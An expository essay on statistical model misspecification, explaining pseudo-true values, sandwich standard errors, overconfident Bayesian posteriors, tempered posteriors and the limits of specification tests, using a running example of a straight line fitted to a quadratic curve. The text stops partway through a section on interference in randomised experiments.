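# Can a misspecified model detect its own ignorance?

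## What does it mean for a learner to be misspecified and ignorant of it?

A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. The term comes from statistics and econometrics, which have long studied what happens when a researcher fits a wrong model and interprets its estimates and margins of error as though it were right. Machine learning has the same problem. A learner here is any procedure that fits a model to data and then predicts, such as a regression, a Bayesian analysis or a neural network. Many learners also estimate their own uncertainty, and people act on those estimates. An economist attaches a margin of error to the effect of a policy, and an engineer sets a robot to stop and call a human when its predictions become too uncertain. But the learner computes its uncertainty from the same model that produced the prediction.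 If the model is wrong, the uncertainty estimate may be wrong too, and it is not obvious that the learner's own calculations would reveal the error.

Models are usually wrong. In *How to Tell That Your Model Is Wrong; and, What Happens Afterwards*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi grants that somebody, at some point, may have written down a completely correct parametric model for the problem at hand, but thinks it would be stupid to assume that this happens often.

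### A straight line through a curve

Suppose y equals x² plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and x is uniform on the interval from -1 to 1. A learner that can represent only straight lines fits one to the data. The best line is flat, at a height of 1/3. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a textbook, works out this line for the same curve with noisier data, which doesn't change the result. The slope is zero because any upward tilt that helps on the right half of the range hurts equally on the left, and the height is the average of x² over the range. At x = 1, the line predicts 0.333, but the true mean is 1. A million more observations would leave the line almost exactly where it is.

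### The vocabulary of inference

A model is a family of probability distributions for the data, one for each value of its parameters. In the example, the parameters are the intercept and slope of the line. The likelihood of a parameter value is the probability, or probability density, that the model with that value assigns to the observed data. Maximum likelihood estimation picks the value with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a distribution over parameter values that represents its beliefs before seeing data. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the product into a probability distribution, called the posterior.

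The standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate across repeated samples from the same process. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method designed to produce intervals that contain the target quantity in 95% of such samples. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. Coverage is how often a method's intervals actually contain their target, and it can be far below the stated level. In a test of a learned model of robot motion, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that intervals that should have contained 68.27% of cases contained 15.31% when the model predicted 100 steps ahead.

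Calibration, the matching idea for probabilities, is agreement between a stated probability and the observed frequency over all the cases in which the learner stated that probability. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, give the example of a language model that assigns 70% to some next token (a word or piece of a word). If the model is calibrated, that token comes next in 70% of the contexts where the model made that exact prediction. They also point out that a predictor that ignores the context, and always gives each token its overall frequency in the language, is fully calibrated despite having learned very little of what there was to learn.

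Coverage has the same weakness, because it too is an average. *Linear Model and Extensions* fits a linear model to Boston house prices and computes a 95% prediction interval for each observation using all the others. The intervals cover 94.9% of the prices, but the predictions for the most expensive houses are quite poor, so the overall figure is of little use to someone who cares about those houses.

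### Where a misspecified model ends up

To say which wrong model a learner settles on, statisticians need a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The usual choice is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Write g for the true distribution and f for the model's. Then

KL(g‖f) = average of [log g(Y) − log f(Y)], with Y drawn from g.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, it equals the squared difference of their means divided by 2σ².

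Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, shows in two steps why this is the right measure for maximum likelihood. As the sample grows, the average log-likelihood of a parameter value θ approaches the average of log f(Y|θ) under the true distribution. That average can be rewritten as

average of log g(Y) − KL(g‖f(·|θ)).

The left-hand term does not contain θ, so the θ that maximises the likelihood also minimises the KL divergence. If the family contains the truth, the smallest divergence is zero and the estimate converges to the truth. Otherwise, it converges to the parameter value whose distribution is closest to the truth, which econometricians call the pseudo-true value. Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (*Econometrica*, Volume 50, Issue 1, 1982) is the standard reference for the rigorous conditions. For a straight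 line with normal noise of fixed size, minimising the divergence means minimising the squared error, which produces the flat line in the example.

According to Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, a Bayesian learner's posterior also concentrates, under standard conditions, around the parameter value with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A Bayesian has to assume both a prior and a likelihood. Jewson notes that the influence of a badly chosen prior fades as data accumulate, but collecting more data generally does not correct a wrong likelihood.

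The reason is that the total error has two parts and the sample size enters only one of them. The distance from the estimate to the pseudo-true value is sampling error, and it typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The distance from the pseudo-true value to the truth is a fixed property of the model, the process and the fitting criterion. So a larger sample makes the learner more precise about the flat line and no better informed about the curve. Its posterior narrows all the while. Bayes' rule can only move probability around among the straight lines, since the curve x² started with a prior probability of zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood is still zero. This is the sense in which a learner can be ignorant of its own misspecification: its reported uncertainty is uncertainty about which line, on the assumption that some line is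 right. (Even that narrower figure can come out wrong unless the analyst uses a correction such as the sandwich covariance, a formula for the spread of an estimate that stays valid when the model is not.)

"Best fit" should not reassure us too much either, because it means best by the learner's own criterion, and a different criterion generally has a different pseudo-true value. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, stress that these values often differ from the quantities economists care about. They cite White's 1982 caution that the estimator has a well-defined limit that may or may not be the parameter of interest.

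A model can also be wrong in a way that the data cannot reveal. Andrews, Chen and Tecchio (2025), in *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, distinguish statistical misspecification, where the model cannot fit the distribution of the data, from econometric misspecification, where the model gets the link between the data and the quantity of interest wrong. Statistical misspecification implies econometric misspecification, but an econometrically misspecified model can still fit the data perfectly. In one of their examples, an analyst estimates the average effect of a treatment, believing that the dose is random. Suppose that, among people with the same baseline, only those on one side of the median response ever receive a dose above zero. The data then look exactly like data from a properly randomised study of a population in which everybody responds like the half that received doses.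 The analyst's model passes every check against the data, but its answer for the whole population is wrong.

### Kinds of uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers usually describe this in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, which no further knowledge of the process would remove. In the example, it is the noise of 0.1. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the process, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, further divide epistemic uncertainty by source.

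Approximation error is the gap between the truth and the best member of the model family. The shortfall of 0.667 at x = 1 is entirely approximation error.

Estimation bias is the gap between that best member and what the training procedure produces on average over many datasets and training runs. It exists even when the family contains the truth.

Variance is the scatter of individual results around that average. Some of it comes from the data, because a different sample would give a different fit. Some comes from training. A neural network starts from random weights and is trained on its examples in a random order, so two runs on identical data produce different fits.

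Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which the learner trained and those in which somebody uses it.

Approximation error can affect modern neural networks as well as straight-line models. A large enough network can approximate practically any function, and Jiménez and colleagues accept that the approximation error vanishes for many deep networks. But a network of fixed size may not be large enough. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues connect the limited capacity of language models to the power law by which their prediction loss falls as they grow. Under that law, a model of any fixed size would have lower loss if it were larger.

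Flexibility also does not, by itself, reduce estimation bias. A flexible model trained on finite data will fit the noise unless it is regularised, meaning that some device favours simple or small solutions. Regularisation deliberately moves the estimate away from the truth. Ridge regression, for example, adds a penalty to the squared error equal to λ times the sum of the squared slopes. *Linear Model and Extensions* derives the resulting bias for a linear model that is entirely correct. With a single predictor scaled to variance 1, the expected estimate is the true slope multiplied by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of observations. With λ = 25, the estimate averages only 80% of the true slope for 100 observations and 99.75% for 10,000. More data reduces this kind of estimation bias, but not approximation error. A learner always has a finite amount of data, however, and nobody has such a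 convenient formula for the bias that remains in a deep network.

Jiménez and colleagues show how such a bias affects the reported uncertainty. They trained small neural networks on a one-dimensional curve that oscillates rapidly in a region with almost no noise. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, and the fitted noise level absorbed the systematic error. In that region, the method therefore reported high aleatoric uncertainty, although there was hardly any, and low epistemic uncertainty, although its predictions were wrong. For practical purposes such a network resembles the straight line. Its model family may contain the true function, but training does not find it, and the resulting error is reported as noise.

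A shift in the distribution of x can change the best fit of a misspecified model. If the true mean is a straight line, the best-fitting line is the same whatever the distribution of x. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that for any nonlinear mean, some change in that distribution changes the best line. If the true curve is x², a learner that sees only values spread evenly between 0 and 1 finds a best line of slope 1, rather than the slope of 0 it would find if x were distributed symmetrically around 0. The process generating the data is the same, but the learner has fitted a different part of the curve and will use its line where it does not apply.

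Researchers still disagree about how to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, and some doubt that the distinction is worth keeping. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, try to derive the competing measures from a common source. They score the true distribution against outcomes that the model would generate, and split the expected score into the randomness within the model's predictions, the spread across its plausible parameter values, and a bias term for the distance between the averaged model and reality. Whatever these components are called, a learner can compute the first two from its model alone, without labelled examples, but computing the bias term requires the true distribution, which the learner lacks.

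### Three tasks

"Can a misspecified model detect its own ignorance?" runs together three tasks of very different difficulty.

Measuring uncertainty about the pseudo-true value means estimating how far the fitted line might lie from the flat line at 1/3, given the sample size. This distance is sampling error, and the data provide direct evidence about it. A learner could estimate it perfectly and still not know that the process is curved.

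A learner, or its user, can notice that the model is wrong by looking for a conflict between the model and the data. *Linear Model and Extensions* recommends plotting the residuals, the differences between observed and fitted values, against x. If a straight line were fitted to x², the residuals would be mostly positive at both ends of the range and negative in the middle, a pattern we wouldn't expect if the data came from a straight line with independent noise. This check works only for statistical misspecification, so it can't help in the treatment example, where the data don't conflict with the model.

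A plot can show that the line is wrong without showing how large its error is for the quantity that matters to a decision. If that quantity can be observed, as the mean of y at x = 1 can, new observations at that point can be used to measure the error. Often it can't be observed, because it is a causal effect or a prediction for conditions that have not yet occurred. Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson state that, in the economic models they study, any value of the quantity of interest is compatible with any distribution of the data unless the misspecification is restricted. The data can put a lower limit on how wrong a model is, but no upper limit.

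## When are a misspecified model's standard errors and posteriors valid?

Measuring the uncertainty about the pseudo-true value is the easiest of these tasks, but the standard errors that most software reports by default can be wrong even for that. The default formula relies on the model's assumptions about the noise. When those assumptions fail, the sandwich covariance can still be used to estimate from the data how much the parameter estimate would vary from sample to sample. The idea goes back to Huber (1967) and White (1982). Geyer (2013), in *5601 Notes*, a course handout, derives it using little more than calculus and the central limit theorem.

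### Deriving the sandwich

Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate from n independent observations, and let θ* be the pseudo-true value. The score of an observation is the derivative of log f(Y|θ) with respect to θ, and it measures how strongly and in which direction that observation pulls the estimate. Let Λ be the variance of a single observation's score at θ*, and let H be the average curvature there, which is minus the average second derivative of log f(Y|θ). Λ and H are both computed under the true distribution g, and both are matrices when there are several parameters.

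At the maximum of the likelihood, the scores add up to zero. If θ̂ is close to θ*, a first-order Taylor expansion of their sum around θ* gives

0 ≈ (sum of the scores at θ*) − nH(θ̂ − θ*),

and therefore

θ̂ − θ* ≈ H⁻¹ × (average score at θ*).

The score at θ* has an expected value of zero, because θ* maximises the expected log-likelihood and a derivative vanishes at an interior maximum. Nothing in this step requires the model to be right. By the central limit theorem, the average score is approximately normal with variance Λ/n. Multiplying it by H⁻¹ puts an H⁻¹ on each side of the variance, so θ̂ is approximately normal around θ* with covariance

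H⁻¹ΛH⁻¹/n.

The formula is called a sandwich because Λ sits between two copies of H⁻¹. In practice, the analyst replaces H with the average curvature in the sample and Λ with the average squared score, both computed at θ̂.

The default formula is H⁻¹/n, which equals the sandwich if Λ = H. A correct model guarantees that equality. To see why, note that the second derivative of log f is f″/f − (f′/f)², where the primes are derivatives with respect to θ. Since f′/f is the score, averaging gives

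H = Λ − average of f″/f.

If the data come from f(·|θ*), averaging f″/f means multiplying it by f and integrating, which leaves the integral of f″. That integral is zero because f integrates to 1 for every θ. If the data come from some other distribution g, the f in the denominator no longer cancels, and the average is generally not zero. It can still be zero by coincidence, so Λ = H doesn't prove that the model is right.

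### The flat line with 10,000 observations

With 10,000 observations, the line fitted to y = x² has residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.314, mostly due to the curve rather than the noise of 0.1. At x = 1, the default standard error of the line's height is about 0.0063, and the sandwich standard error is about 0.0074. The default is too small because it assumes the residuals are equally large everywhere, but they are largest at the ends of the range, where observations also have the most influence on the slope.

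The default 95% interval covers the pseudo-true prediction of 1/3 in about 90% of samples, and the sandwich interval covers it in 95%. Neither ever covers the true mean of 1, which is 0.667 away, or about 90 sandwich standard errors. More data shrink both standard errors at the same rate, so the default interval still covers the pseudo-true prediction in 90% of samples. The error stays at 0.667, which is about 900 standard errors with a million observations.

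The sandwich correction can also narrow an interval. Geyer fits the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, to a small dataset. The default 95% interval runs from 4.33 to 5.41, and the sandwich interval from 4.48 to 5.27. The statistician Andreas Buja and colleagues note that, in theory, the two kinds of standard error can differ by any amount in either direction.

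The sandwich estimator is a large-sample approximation, and this version also assumes independent observations. When Geyer estimates the scale of the Cauchy distribution as well as its centre, the sandwich interval for the scale runs from −0.03 to 1.96. A scale cannot be negative, and Geyer attributes the impossible lower limit to the small sample.

*Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression* (Hansen, 2025) shows that intervals based on conventional robust standard errors have a worst-case coverage of zero, even in plain linear regression. A single observation with an extreme x can make them fail. The fitted line passes so close to that point that its residual is tiny, so the formula treats the point as adding almost no variability. Hansen recommends a jackknife, which refits the model with one observation, or one cluster of related observations, left out at a time and measures how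 far the estimate moves. Its variance estimate is never biased downward. The problem hardly matters with 10,000 evenly spread values of x, but a robust standard error is much less trustworthy when it comes from a few dozen unevenly spread ones.

### The width of the posterior

If the model is correct and standard conditions hold, the posterior in large samples is approximately normal, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with covariance H⁻¹/n (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem). This is also the sampling covariance of the estimate, so a 95% credible interval is approximately a 95% confidence interval.

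Berk (1966) showed that the posterior under a misspecified model still concentrates around the pseudo-true value. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), reviewed by Jewson, gave conditions under which it is also approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/n. But the estimate's sampling covariance is the sandwich covariance, so credible intervals are no longer valid confidence intervals.

This follows from Bayes' rule. Near its peak, the log-likelihood is approximately a constant minus (n/2)(θ − θ̂)ᵀH(θ − θ̂). Exponentiating this gives a normal density with covariance H⁻¹/n, which does not involve Λ, and in a large sample the prior barely changes it. The data contain the information needed to estimate Λ, but Bayes' rule does not use it because Λ and H are equal under the model.

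The error in the posterior's width depends on what the learner assumes about the noise. Suppose a Bayesian learner fits a straight line to the 10,000 observations and correctly assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. Its posterior standard deviation for the height of the line at x = 1 is 0.002, although the height varies by 0.0074 from sample to sample, and its 95% credible interval covers the pseudo-true prediction in only about 40% of samples. If the learner wrongly assumes a noise level of 0.5, the posterior standard deviation is 0.010 and coverage is about 99%. If it estimates the noise level from the data, it gets 0.314, and coverage is 90%, the same as with the default standard error. The learner with the correct noise level is the most overconfident of the three because it has no way to account for the curvature.

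Chib, Shin and Simoni (2019), in *Bayesian Estimation and Comparison of Conditional Moment Models*, measured the effect in a Bayesian method that assumes no particular noise distribution, only moment conditions, which are statements that certain averages equal zero. They simulated data from a line with intercept 1 and slope 1, with skewed noise whose spread changed with x, and estimated the slope under the condition that the errors average zero at every x. For the misspecified version, they fixed the intercept at 0.5. The pseudo-true slope was then 1.004, so it hardly matters whether an interval is meant to cover the pseudo-true slope or the true one.

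| Observations | Coverage of 90% credible sets, correct model | Coverage of 90% credible sets, misspecified model |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 91% | 86% |
| 1,000 | around 90% | 80% |

Each figure comes from only 100 simulated datasets, so it has a sampling error of three or four percentage points. The shortfall at 1,000 observations is too large to be due to chance. The drop from 86% to 80% is at most weak evidence of a real decline, but there is no sign that more data would fix the problem. Chib and colleagues add that coverage can exceed the stated level in other settings.

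One way to correct the posterior's width is to replace the posterior with a normal distribution that is centred on the maximum likelihood estimate and has the sandwich covariance. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, shows that this generally lowers the asymptotic risk of inference about the pseudo-true value, meaning the average loss over repeated large samples.

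The gain from correcting the posterior's width depends on the decision. Under squared error, a learner that reports a single best guess reports the centre of its posterior, so the width has no effect. Width matters when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. Suppose the loss from underestimating the height of the line at x = 1 is nine times the loss from overestimating it by the same amount. The best report is then the 90th percentile of a correctly sized posterior, which falls below the pseudo-true height in 10% of samples. The learner that assumes a noise level of 0.1 reports too low a height in about 36% of samples, and its average loss is about 60% higher than that of the best report. The learner that estimates the noise reports too low a height in about 14% of samples, and its average loss is only 2% higher.

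Müller's result applies to large samples in which the estimate is approximately normal, with loss measured relative to the pseudo-true value. Müller warns that such inference makes sense only if the pseudo-true value is still the object of interest, as Andrews and colleagues note in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*.

### Is the pseudo-true value worth knowing?

The statistician David Freedman (2006) argued in *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* that robust standard errors are unlikely to help much when a model is nearly correct, because the usual ones are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, he argued, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameter being estimated probably means little. The running example illustrates this second case at x = 1, where even the corrected interval never contains the truth.

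Freedman's dilemma leaves out models that specify the mean correctly but the noise incorrectly. Suppose the true mean is a straight line and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to |x|. The default 95% interval then covers the true slope in about 86% of large samples. If the noise is instead proportional to 1 − |x|, so that it is greatest in the middle of the range, coverage is above 99.9%. In both cases the default standard errors are far off even though the model's mean is correct. The pseudo-true slope is still the true slope, and the sandwich interval covers it 95% of the time.

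When the mean is also wrong, only a more modest defence is possible. Buja and colleagues propose interpreting regression slopes as summaries of the joint distribution of x and y. The flat line then means that y has no overall upward or downward trend between −1 and 1, and it is the best straight-line predictor of new observations drawn from the same range. Both statements are true, but they don't describe y at x = 1 specifically.

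*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2017) calls a fitted model reliable when the squared error it predicts equals its actual squared error, averaged over all x. If a linear model also estimates the noise level, its pseudo-true value is always reliable, even when the mean is wrong. The flat line, for example, correctly predicts its average squared error of about 0.099. So a misspecified model can be exactly right about its average squared error without showing where the errors are largest. At x = 1, the average squared error is about 0.454, more than four times the average over all x. A 95% prediction interval based on the flat line runs from about −0.28 to 0.95, and it contains around 96% of all outcomes but only 31% of those at x = 1.

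Whether a pseudo-true value is useful therefore depends on what somebody wants to do with it, and economists face this problem regularly. An instrumental variable affects whether people receive a treatment but does not otherwise affect the outcome. The simplest model that uses one assumes that the treatment has the same effect on everybody. Suppose instead that the treatment raises income by 2 units for the 40% of people whose treatment the instrument changes, and does nothing for the rest. With a single instrument that never pushes anybody away from treatment, the estimate converges to 2, which is the correct effect for those 40%. But Andrews and colleagues consider a policymaker whose best subsidy equals the average effect in the whole population, which here is 0.8. For that policymaker, an estimate near 2 is of little use, even if its standard error is small.

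They also ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong would still act on the pseudo-true value. To remove sampling error, they assume that the distribution of the data is known perfectly. They then study priors under which the model's overall misfit captures everything relevant to the decision. Within that class, the posterior for the true parameter concentrates on the pseudo-true value only under priors that treat misspecification as negligible, and seemingly small changes to the prior break the result. A Bayesian with such a prior must also keep believing that the misspecification is as small as the data permit, even after learning that the model is badly wrong. That belief seems hard to defend in most applications, so I agree with Freedman to the extent that a pseudo-true value needs its own argument for relevance, which a robust standard error can't supply.

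### When the posterior misses the pseudo-true value

The discussion so far assumes that the posterior reaches the pseudo-true value reasonably quickly. Grünwald and van Ommen constructed a simple regression problem in which it does not. They toss a fair coin for each observation. If it lands heads, x is uniform between −1 and 1 and y is pure noise around zero, and if it lands tails, x and y are both zero. The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x.

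That assumption is the only thing wrong with the model. The true mean is zero everywhere, and the simplest polynomial, which represents it perfectly, starts with substantial prior probability. With 100 observations, the Bayesian learner still fits a wiggly curve that predicts badly, even though the points at (0, 0) lie exactly on the correct curve. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained it only on the points for which the model is correct, it performed very well.

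They trace the failure to what they call hypercompression. A Bayesian learner predicts with a weighted average of all the distributions in its posterior, and this average need not belong to the model family. In the example, half the data hold every plausible polynomial close to zero at x = 0, but the polynomials differ elsewhere. Their average is therefore narrow at x = 0 and wide elsewhere, like the real data and unlike any single member of the family. As a result, it can assign higher probability to the observations than the best single member does. Bayes' rule therefore favors the combination, even though most of the polynomials in it describe the data poorly.

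The longer first version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), reports experiments with separate random predictors in place of polynomials. Only four predictors affected the outcome, and the learner chose among models with up to 50 or up to 100 predictors. When the model was correct, Bayesian inference performed very well, and raising the limit to 100 made no visible difference. When half the points were replaced by zeros, it selected models that were too complex, predicted poorly and was overconfident, since its actual squared error exceeded its own estimate of that error. It eventually recovered, but needed far more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50.

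Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with infinitely many candidates the learner would never recover. Their experiments do not prove this, as they acknowledge, although earlier work by Grünwald and Langford proved inconsistency in a related but more artificial classification problem. They also describe their set-up as "evilly chosen", but the effect persisted on a smaller scale when they moved the easy points elsewhere and gave them a little noise. Even with finitely many candidates, the large-sample theorems can be true of a model but describe its behavior only at sample sizes that nobody will ever collect.

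### What tempering repairs

A tempered posterior, which is one kind of generalised posterior, raises the likelihood to a power w, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihoodʷ.

Setting w = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, and w = 0 leaves the prior unchanged. Values in between give the data less weight than ordinary inference does. In large samples, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/(wn), so halving w doubles the variance.

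Choosing w is difficult. The natural Bayesian choice, the value that makes the data most probable, tends to be close to 1 and doesn't help, because the same misleading average scores well on that criterion. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm goes through the data in order. For each candidate w, it forms the tempered posterior from the earlier observations and tests it on the next one. It scores each parameter value separately and then averages the scores, instead of scoring the averaged prediction, so a set of bad polynomials can no longer score well because their average predicts well. In the polynomial example, the algorithm chose a w of about 0.4 and predicted very well. In the experiments with random predictors, it needed about twice as many observations as with a correct model to reach the same error, which is reasonable when half of them carry almost no information.

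Tempering can also widen a posterior that is too narrow, but a single value of w can't always correct the width for every quantity. For the Bayesian learner that assumes a noise level of 0.1, matching the sampling spread of its line requires a w of about 0.10 at x = 0 and about 0.07 at x = 1. Jewson describes other methods that make the posterior's covariance match the sandwich for all parameters at once, either by adjusting the curvature of the log-likelihood or by replacing the log-likelihood with an expression built from the scores and their estimated variance.

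A Gibbs posterior changes the pseudo-true value itself, because it replaces the negative log-likelihood with any loss function the analyst chooses. With absolute error in place of squared error, the best line through the running example is still flat, but its height is the median of y, about 0.26, instead of the mean, 1/3. This is useful when the log-likelihood gives too much weight to outliers, or when the task calls for a median. But a loss function has no natural scale. Jewson points out that multiplying the loss by a constant changes the width of the posterior but not the best parameter, so the analyst has to calibrate the width another way.

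Grünwald and van Ommen, in the supplementary material to their 2017 paper, list the remaining problems. No learning rate helps if the prior puts too little probability near the best-fitting distribution. Nobody has a general method for a learner with several unrelated tasks, such as predicting both the mean and the median, because the best parameters may differ between tasks. It is still unclear in general what a credible set around the pseudo-true value means. The guarantees for SafeBayes held only under fairly restrictive conditions, and its choice of w can depend on the order of the data even when that order is arbitrary.

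No value of w makes the line curve, either. With 10,000 observations and any of the learning rates above, the learner's posterior at x = 1 is still centred near 1/3. But Grünwald and van Ommen treat a selected w well below 1 as a sign that the model cannot be right as it stands, which makes the algorithm a rough specification test.

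## Can data show a model that it is wrong?

A specification test gives a more formal warning than a low learning rate. The analyst works out something that must hold if the model is correct, then checks whether the data depart from it by more than chance would explain. A test's level is the probability that it rejects a correct model, usually set at 5%. Its power is the probability that it rejects a particular wrong model. If the power is no higher than the level, the test is worthless against that wrong model, because the analyst could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting models at random 5% of the time.

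### What the tests compare

White's information matrix test checks whether Λ, the variance of the score, equals H, the average curvature, as it should if the model is correct. The analyst estimates both and rejects the model if they differ by more than sampling error can explain, without having to specify an alternative model. In logistic regression, which models the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, the test can detect omitted variables, nonlinearity, differences between individuals, and a wrong formula for turning predictors into a probability, according to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026).

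In a linear regression, comparing the intercept and slope entries tests whether the size of the residuals is related to x. For the flat line fitted to x² between −1 and 1, the residuals are largest at the ends, and the slope's entry in Λ is 51% larger than its entry in H. With 10,000 observations, the test rejects the line almost every time.

Other errors leave those entries equal. Suppose the true mean is 0.1 above a flat line wherever |x| exceeds 1/2, and 0.1 below it elsewhere. The residuals are then equally large, on average, at every x. A test that uses only the intercept and slope entries rejects this model no more often than a correct one, although a residual plot would show the steps. The full test also compares the entries for the noise level, so it could still detect the steps from the unusual shape of the residuals' distribution, but it is unreliable in small samples.

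A test of over-identifying conditions needs a model that imposes more conditions than it has parameters. Least squares chooses the line for which the residuals and the residuals times x both average zero. Some line always satisfies these two conditions, so they can't reveal an error. But if the true mean is a straight line, the residuals times x² must also average zero. For the flat line that average is 0.089, and no other line satisfies all three conditions. The J-statistic measures how far the three averages are from zero for the line that comes closest to satisfying the conditions, giving more weight to the averages that the data determine precisely. If the model is correct, the statistic has approximately a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with one degree of freedom per surplus condition, and an improbably large value counts against the model.

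The power of this test depends on which conditions the analyst adds. If the true curve is x³, the best line is 0.6x. The line is wrong by 0.4 at x = 1, but it satisfies all three conditions exactly, because its errors at x and −x cancel when multiplied by x². No amount of data would reveal the error unless the analyst added another condition, such as one involving x³.

Economists often apply the J-test to several instruments. In the earlier example, an instrument changed the treatment of 40% of people, whose income rose by 2 units, while nobody else would have gained anything. A second instrument that affected only people from the other 60% would give an estimate near 0, and the J-test would reject the assumption that everybody responds alike. If the second instrument affected the same 40% instead, it would also give 2, and the test would not reject the assumption, although the average effect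 in the population is 0.8.

Published research rarely includes the test. In *The purpose of an estimator is what it does*, Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers published in the *American Economic Review* between 2020 and 2024 that used such conditions or related methods to fit models. Of these, 22 had surplus conditions, but only 3 reported a J-test or J-statistic. Informal comparisons, such as plots of the gaps between the model and the data, appeared in 25 of the 36. Andrews and colleagues find this reasonable if researchers already assume that their model is wrong, because those researchers want to know where it fits badly, and a yes-or-no result adds little.

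A posterior predictive check is the usual Bayesian counterpart. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new dataset from each, and compares some feature of the simulated data with the same feature of the real data. For the flat line fitted to 10,000 observations, the average of y where |x| exceeds 0.9 is close to 0.33 in the simulations and about 0.90 in the real data. The model would pass if the analyst compared the overall variance of y instead, because the model estimates its noise level from that variance. The check can only detect errors that affect the chosen feature, and it tends to be lenient because it tests the model on the data used to fit it.

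A flexible curve can replace the hand-picked feature. Shalizi (2024), in *Testing Parametric Regression Specifications with Nonparametric Regression*, points out that adding a quadratic term may miss a cubic departure, and compares the straight line with a smoother, a method that fits a curve without assuming its shape in advance. The smoother nearly always fits somewhat better, even when the line is correct, so Shalizi simulates data from the fitted line to see how much improvement to expect by chance. In one example with 300 observations, the true curve was log(1 + x), with x between 0 and 3, and the line accounted for 81% of the variance. The smoother reduced the mean squared error from 0.031 to 0.024, a larger improvement than in any of 200 simulated datasets, so the test rejected the line. With many predictors the method loses power, because the smoother needs much of the data to find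 the general shape of the curve.

### Freedman's argument

Each of these tests detects some errors well and others poorly. Freedman (2009), in *Statistical Models and Causal Inference*, argues that no test or collection of tests, however large, can detect every kind of error. Even the basic assumption that observations are independent cannot be tested against dependence in general with power above the test's level.

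Any test of independence that accepts a dataset and all very slight variations of it will also accept the output of some completely dependent process. Suppose the dataset is 100 numbers between 0 and 1, and each run of the process produces those same numbers with one tiny random amount added to all of them. Anyone who knew the process could work out the other 99 numbers from the first, yet the test would accept every run. A second run would expose the process, but the analyst has only one dataset, and it looks like an ordinary independent sample.

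Nobody expects to meet that process in practice, but Hennig (2021) analyses a much more ordinary case in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations*. Every pair of normally distributed observations in this case has the same positive correlation, as happens, for example, when a thermometer has an unknown random offset that affects all its readings equally. The readings then scatter exactly as independent readings of a slightly different temperature would. Hennig proves that no test can distinguish any two values of the correlation, including zero, even with unlimited readings.

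If the correlation is 0.1, the usual 95% interval for the temperature contains the true value in about 43% of samples of 100 readings. With 10,000 readings, coverage falls to about 5% because the interval shrinks while the offset stays the same. An analyst with several thermometers could detect the problem if they knew which thermometer produced each reading. Hennig concludes that data can reveal dependence only if it follows a known ordering or a known variable, or if it makes particular patterns in the data unusually common or rare, and that the analyst has to specify in advance what to look for.

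Similar limits apply even when the observations are independent. An analyst who has left a variable X out of a model may want to know whether X is still related to the outcome Y once the model accounts for Z. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) describes a theorem by Shah and Peters for continuous variables whose joint distribution is otherwise unrestricted. If a test has a false alarm rate of at most 5% in every case without such a relationship, it has at most a 5% chance of detecting the relationship in any case with one. This is because the relationship could always come from digits of Z too fine for the test to use.

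Sutherland considers a weaker requirement, under which the false-alarm rate must eventually fall to 5% in each case but may take arbitrarily long in some. The power of any such test still stays as close to 5% as one likes against some real relationships. But Sutherland constructs a test whose power in the limit exceeds 5% against every relationship and reaches 100% for those above a chosen strength. Freedman's conclusion is therefore too strong for this problem if one accepts the weaker guarantee, which most widely used tests offer anyway. Good tests also exist if Z takes only separate values, or if the distribution of X and Y changes smoothly with Z. The analyst must assume this smoothness, because the data can't establish it.

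### An impossibility theorem for experiments

Gao, Harshaw and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Impossibility of Specification Testing of Interference Models* that these problems also arise in randomised experiments with interference, even though the researcher controls who receives the treatment. Interference means that one person's treatment can affect another person's outcome, as with vaccination. Researchers usually handle it with an exposure mapping, a summary of everybody's treatments that is meant to capture everything that affects one person's outcome. The summary might be the person's own treatment and the number of treated neighbours, for instance. A specification test would check whether the summary leaves out anything that matters.

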